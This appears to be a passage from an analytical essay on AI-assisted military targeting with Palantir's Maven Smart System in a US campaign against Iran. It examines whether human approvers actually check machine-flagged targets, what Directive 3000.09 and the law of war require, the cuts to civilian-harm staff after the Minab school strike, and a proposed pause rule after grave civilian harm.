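| The click records a decision reached elsewhere | The 18th Airborne Corps describes vetting and validating detections before they go to the Target Workbench | Whether staff in Iran kept to that order under pressure |
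| Commanders set the criteria beforehand | Army target lists and selection standards do this | Whether this lorry meets them, and who is standing beside it |
| Several people review each target | The targeting procedure and accounts from units | Whether the reviewers look at different evidence |
| Customers can require approvals, and the software logs changes | Palantir's 2023 brochure | What minimum each command sets, and whether the log shows that anyone opened the image |
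| The older, manual method bred its own errors | Stanley's account of moving detections between eight or nine systems | How often those errors occurred |

The last reply is partly persuasive. Probasco describes the process without MSS as manual and prone to error from data collection to final permission. An analyst who types a latitude of 27.1021 instead of 27.1012 moves the aim point by about 100 metres, which may put it on the building next door. Software prevents that mistake by passing the coordinates on automatically. But it cannot correct a false label, and it sends false labels to the launcher as quickly as true ones. Copying by hand may occasionally have helped, because it made someone look at the entry again.

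A click only records a decision. A judge can sign a warrant in a second, and her signature is worth something if she has read the file and would have refused a bad warrant. Target approvals could be tested the same way. Suppose 90 of every 100 targets reaching an approver are sound. If she approves 99 per cent of the sound targets and 95 per cent of the unsound ones, about 90.4 per cent of the targets she approves are sound, so her review has added almost nothing. If she approves 95 per cent of the sound targets and 30 per cent of the unsound ones, the share rises to 96.6 per cent.

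An officer who checks a target before approving it and one who doesn't press the same button, and the log for any single target would look much the same. Even a very high approval rate would not prove that an officer was approving targets without checking them, since a careful staff may send her hardly any bad ones. Exercises seeded with known false targets would show whether officers check, but if the Pentagon has tested approving officers this way, it has not released the results.

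The critics' weakest claim is that the design makes refusal harder. It has some support, since Stanley's board had no column for rejected targets and CSIS praises MSS for making the review of AI labels "quick and straightforward". But analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps can reject a detection as well as accept it, and the public demonstrations do not show how many clicks a refusal takes. Officers may feel more pressure from other people than from the design, because they probably have to explain refusing a target in the middle of a campaign but usually have to explain an approval only if something goes wrong.

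### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It says autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank possible targets, but it attacks only those an operator has selected.

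The directive does not define "appropriate". At United Nations talks in 2018, American diplomats said that the right level of human judgement varies with the situation and need not involve manual control of the weapon. They said a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. So the directive does not ban weapons that select their own targets, though many of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. It also does not specify how long an approver must look at a target, or how many people must review it.

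The directive probably does not cover MSS, because it applies to weapon systems and MSS is software for viewing data and managing decisions. Probasco lists the directive first among the policies that guide the military's use of AI, but that list is about military AI in general. The directive could still apply, because the Pentagon defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment. Palantir staff told Rozouvan that parts of the platform can connect a sensor to a weapon once a person has approved the target. If a command set up MSS that way, it would be difficult to separate the decision aid from the weapon.

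Even then, MSS would most likely comply. An operator selects each target, so the combination would be semi-autonomous at most. The central requirement also concerns what the design allows people to do, so a screen that lets an officer open the image and refuse the target satisfies it, even if she never opens one.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, fit the problem better. They cover all military uses of AI, and under them personnel should exercise appropriate judgement and care. A deputy secretary's memorandum reaffirmed the principles in 2021. But they don't define "appropriate" any better, and they don't specify any check for an approver to carry out.

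According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that support or materially influence target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. MSS fits that description, and the proposal suggests that in mid-2026 the committee did not think the existing policy clearly covered such software.

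It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive or its targeting doctrine during 2026. Outsiders could easily miss an important change because classified rules of engagement and command orders determine who may approve which targets. For example, a commander can lower the rank required to approve a target without a new edition of the joint manual.

The Pentagon's own rules also matter more than they did a year ago. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "any lawful use" of Claude. If other suppliers accept such terms, only the law and Pentagon policy will limit how officers use their language models in targeting.

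### What the law of war asks of an approver

The law of war applies whether or not the directive does. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards verification as a customary duty that binds every party to a conflict. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Lawyers judge the decision on the information available at the time, so a mistake made honestly and with care need not be a violation.

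To meet this duty, an approver needs some idea of how far to trust the model, but she does not have to understand how it works inside. Commanders have long relied on sources they could not inspect, such as an informant's memory or another agency's satellite. An officer who knew that an informant had been wrong half the time in one town would want other evidence before ordering an attack there. Similarly, an approver should know roughly how often the model's "launcher" labels are wrong in this terrain and weather, how old the image is, and whether anything besides the model supports the label. If nobody can tell her, she should treat the label as a lead that someone still has to check.

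In the orchard case, the launcher may drive off within ten minutes. The staff have time to open the drone image, which takes a few seconds, and compare it with the radar track, which might take a minute, but they can't wait a day for a new satellite image. If the target is a building that will still be there next week, they can usually order the new image, search public maps and ask another analyst to look. An approver who skipped all these checks could not excuse herself by saying the model was opaque, because none of them requires access to the model.

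Time pressure is harder to assess as an excuse, because commanders create some of it. They do not choose the shortage of time when enemy rockets are already in the air, but on 28 February the United States and Israel chose when to attack. The staff at Central Command may have done everything they could in the hours they had, but the duty also applies to the people who set those hours, because they were planning the attack too. This is the main legal weakness in any defence of the Minab strike that relies on haste, though it would be a weaker objection if intelligence had shown that waiting would cost lives or let important targets escape.

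A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that two American strikes in the opening attack, including the one on the school, may have been war crimes (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Shrivastav reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" for this, a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need. A state can breach its duty to verify targets without any individual committing a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or, on some views, recklessness. The reported decision to bypass warnings about old intelligence therefore matters more to criminal liability than the presence of AI.

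The duty also continues after approval. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, so someone has to watch for that and be able to stop the weapon. A faster link between approval and launch leaves less time to call off the attack if, for example, someone notices farm workers walking back into the orchard.

### Fewer people to do the checking

How much a staff can check depends on how many people it has. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then the secretary of defense, approved an action plan to reduce civilian casualties, building on the work of three predecessors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* traces the plan to the first Trump administration and to a 2018 demand from Congress for a centre that would develop training and doctrine on protecting civilians. The second Trump administration has cut the effort.

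Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, the clearest public figure for those cuts. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over two 12-hour shifts would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work could have spent more than 14 minutes on each, enough in many cases to compare the site with a recent image. A single specialist would have to concentrate on targets that already looked doubtful, and little in the database made the building at Minab look doubtful.

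The cut also undermines the reply that several people review each target. A civilian-harm specialist is useful partly because, unlike the rest of the staff, she asks who lives, works or studies at the site. A lawyer who reads "naval base" in the file may have no reason to ask. The remaining reviewers could all do their jobs competently and still approve the school as a target.

Some targeting experts hope software can do part of this work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an idea to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. This would address the failure at Minab more directly than a better computer-vision model would. But public maps are also out of date in places, and an enemy could add a false school to one. If the check flagged one target in 20, the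 first 38 days in Iran would have produced about 650 cases for people to resolve, or 17 a day, which one specialist could handle if she had no other duties.

### A pause after grave harm

Hudson wants Congress to go further and adopt a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the relevant AI system would be temporarily suspended from comparable missions. An independent review of the data and the approval process would follow, and the Pentagon would have to explain publicly what part the system had played. The rule would not treat every civilian death as a crime, nor would it ban military AI.

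Hudson borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its operators have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new features until they understand the problem. The comparison supports a milder rule than the one he proposes, because the engineers freeze changes but usually keep the service running. For MSS, that might mean no new functions and no new users for targeting until the review was complete. To justify switching off the system, Hudson would also have to argue that it's too dangerous to use in the meantime. The Red Cross comes closer to making that argument in a 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, which Hudson cites. It recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

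It is hard to decide what to suspend. MSS shows no-strike areas and friendly forces as well as targets, and staff who lost it during a war would go back to copying data between older systems. They would also still use the same target database, which was the best-documented source of error at Minab. A narrower pause would make more sense. For instance, commanders could stop attacking buildings whose database entries nobody had checked against a recent image, but keep using MSS to track launchers.

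Such a pause could have covered many targets. By 6 March, Reuters had reported that American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the school strike. If the pace of the first four days held, American forces had hit roughly 3,000 targets by then. The White House counted 13,000 by 8 April, so about 10,000 would have been hit later. Some of those must have been buildings from the same old lists, though the Pentagon has not published how many.

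Congress would also have to decide who judges the evidence. If the Pentagon does, it can delay, as it has with the Minab inquiry, but an enemy could invent a massacre to slow an American campaign if any credible allegation is enough to trigger a pause. An independent panel with access to classified imagery and a deadline of a few days would reduce both risks. Commanders might still avoid recording how they used AI so that they don't trigger the rule, and Central Command has already told investigators that it could not tell which strikes Maven had supported. A stop rule would therefore have to require them to keep those records. Hudson points out that the House committee's proposal to extend AI policy to decision support contains no automatic pause and no guarantee of a public answer.

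### Palantir's case for civilian protection

Palantir has also begun to talk more about civilians. In November, TIME linked this change to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress next year and are preparing to investigate Palantir's government contracts. Palantir has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, who says his role is advisory and does not include lobbying. The company earned nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, much of it from the Pentagon, so it has good reason to worry about hearings.

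Palantir has offered little public evidence that AI reduces collateral damage, though its commercial motive does not make the claim false. Sankar made the claim during the war, according to the summary in Fox News' *Palantir executive reveals how US-Iran conflict spotlights use of AI in warfare*, which gives no figures. Shabibi found no sign of such a reduction in Somalia, though his data were too weak to rule one out. MSS could plausibly protect people. It can show a clinic and a launcher on the same map, but this helps only if the clinic is in the data. Maven also once spotted a shepherd much faster than an analyst did, but this helps only if someone acts on the alert in time.

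Palantir has also tried to limit its responsibility. An older statement, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts*, describes AI as "a tool among other tools". After Minab, the company refused to accept responsibility for deficiencies in the intelligence, a position that may be correct under its contracts. But finding such deficiencies is one of the most useful things the software could do for civilians, and MSS now has a function that looks for them. If Palantir wants credit for that function, it should ask the Pentagon to release the number of targets it has flagged, how many of the flagged targets staff then removed, and how many mistakes the function missed.
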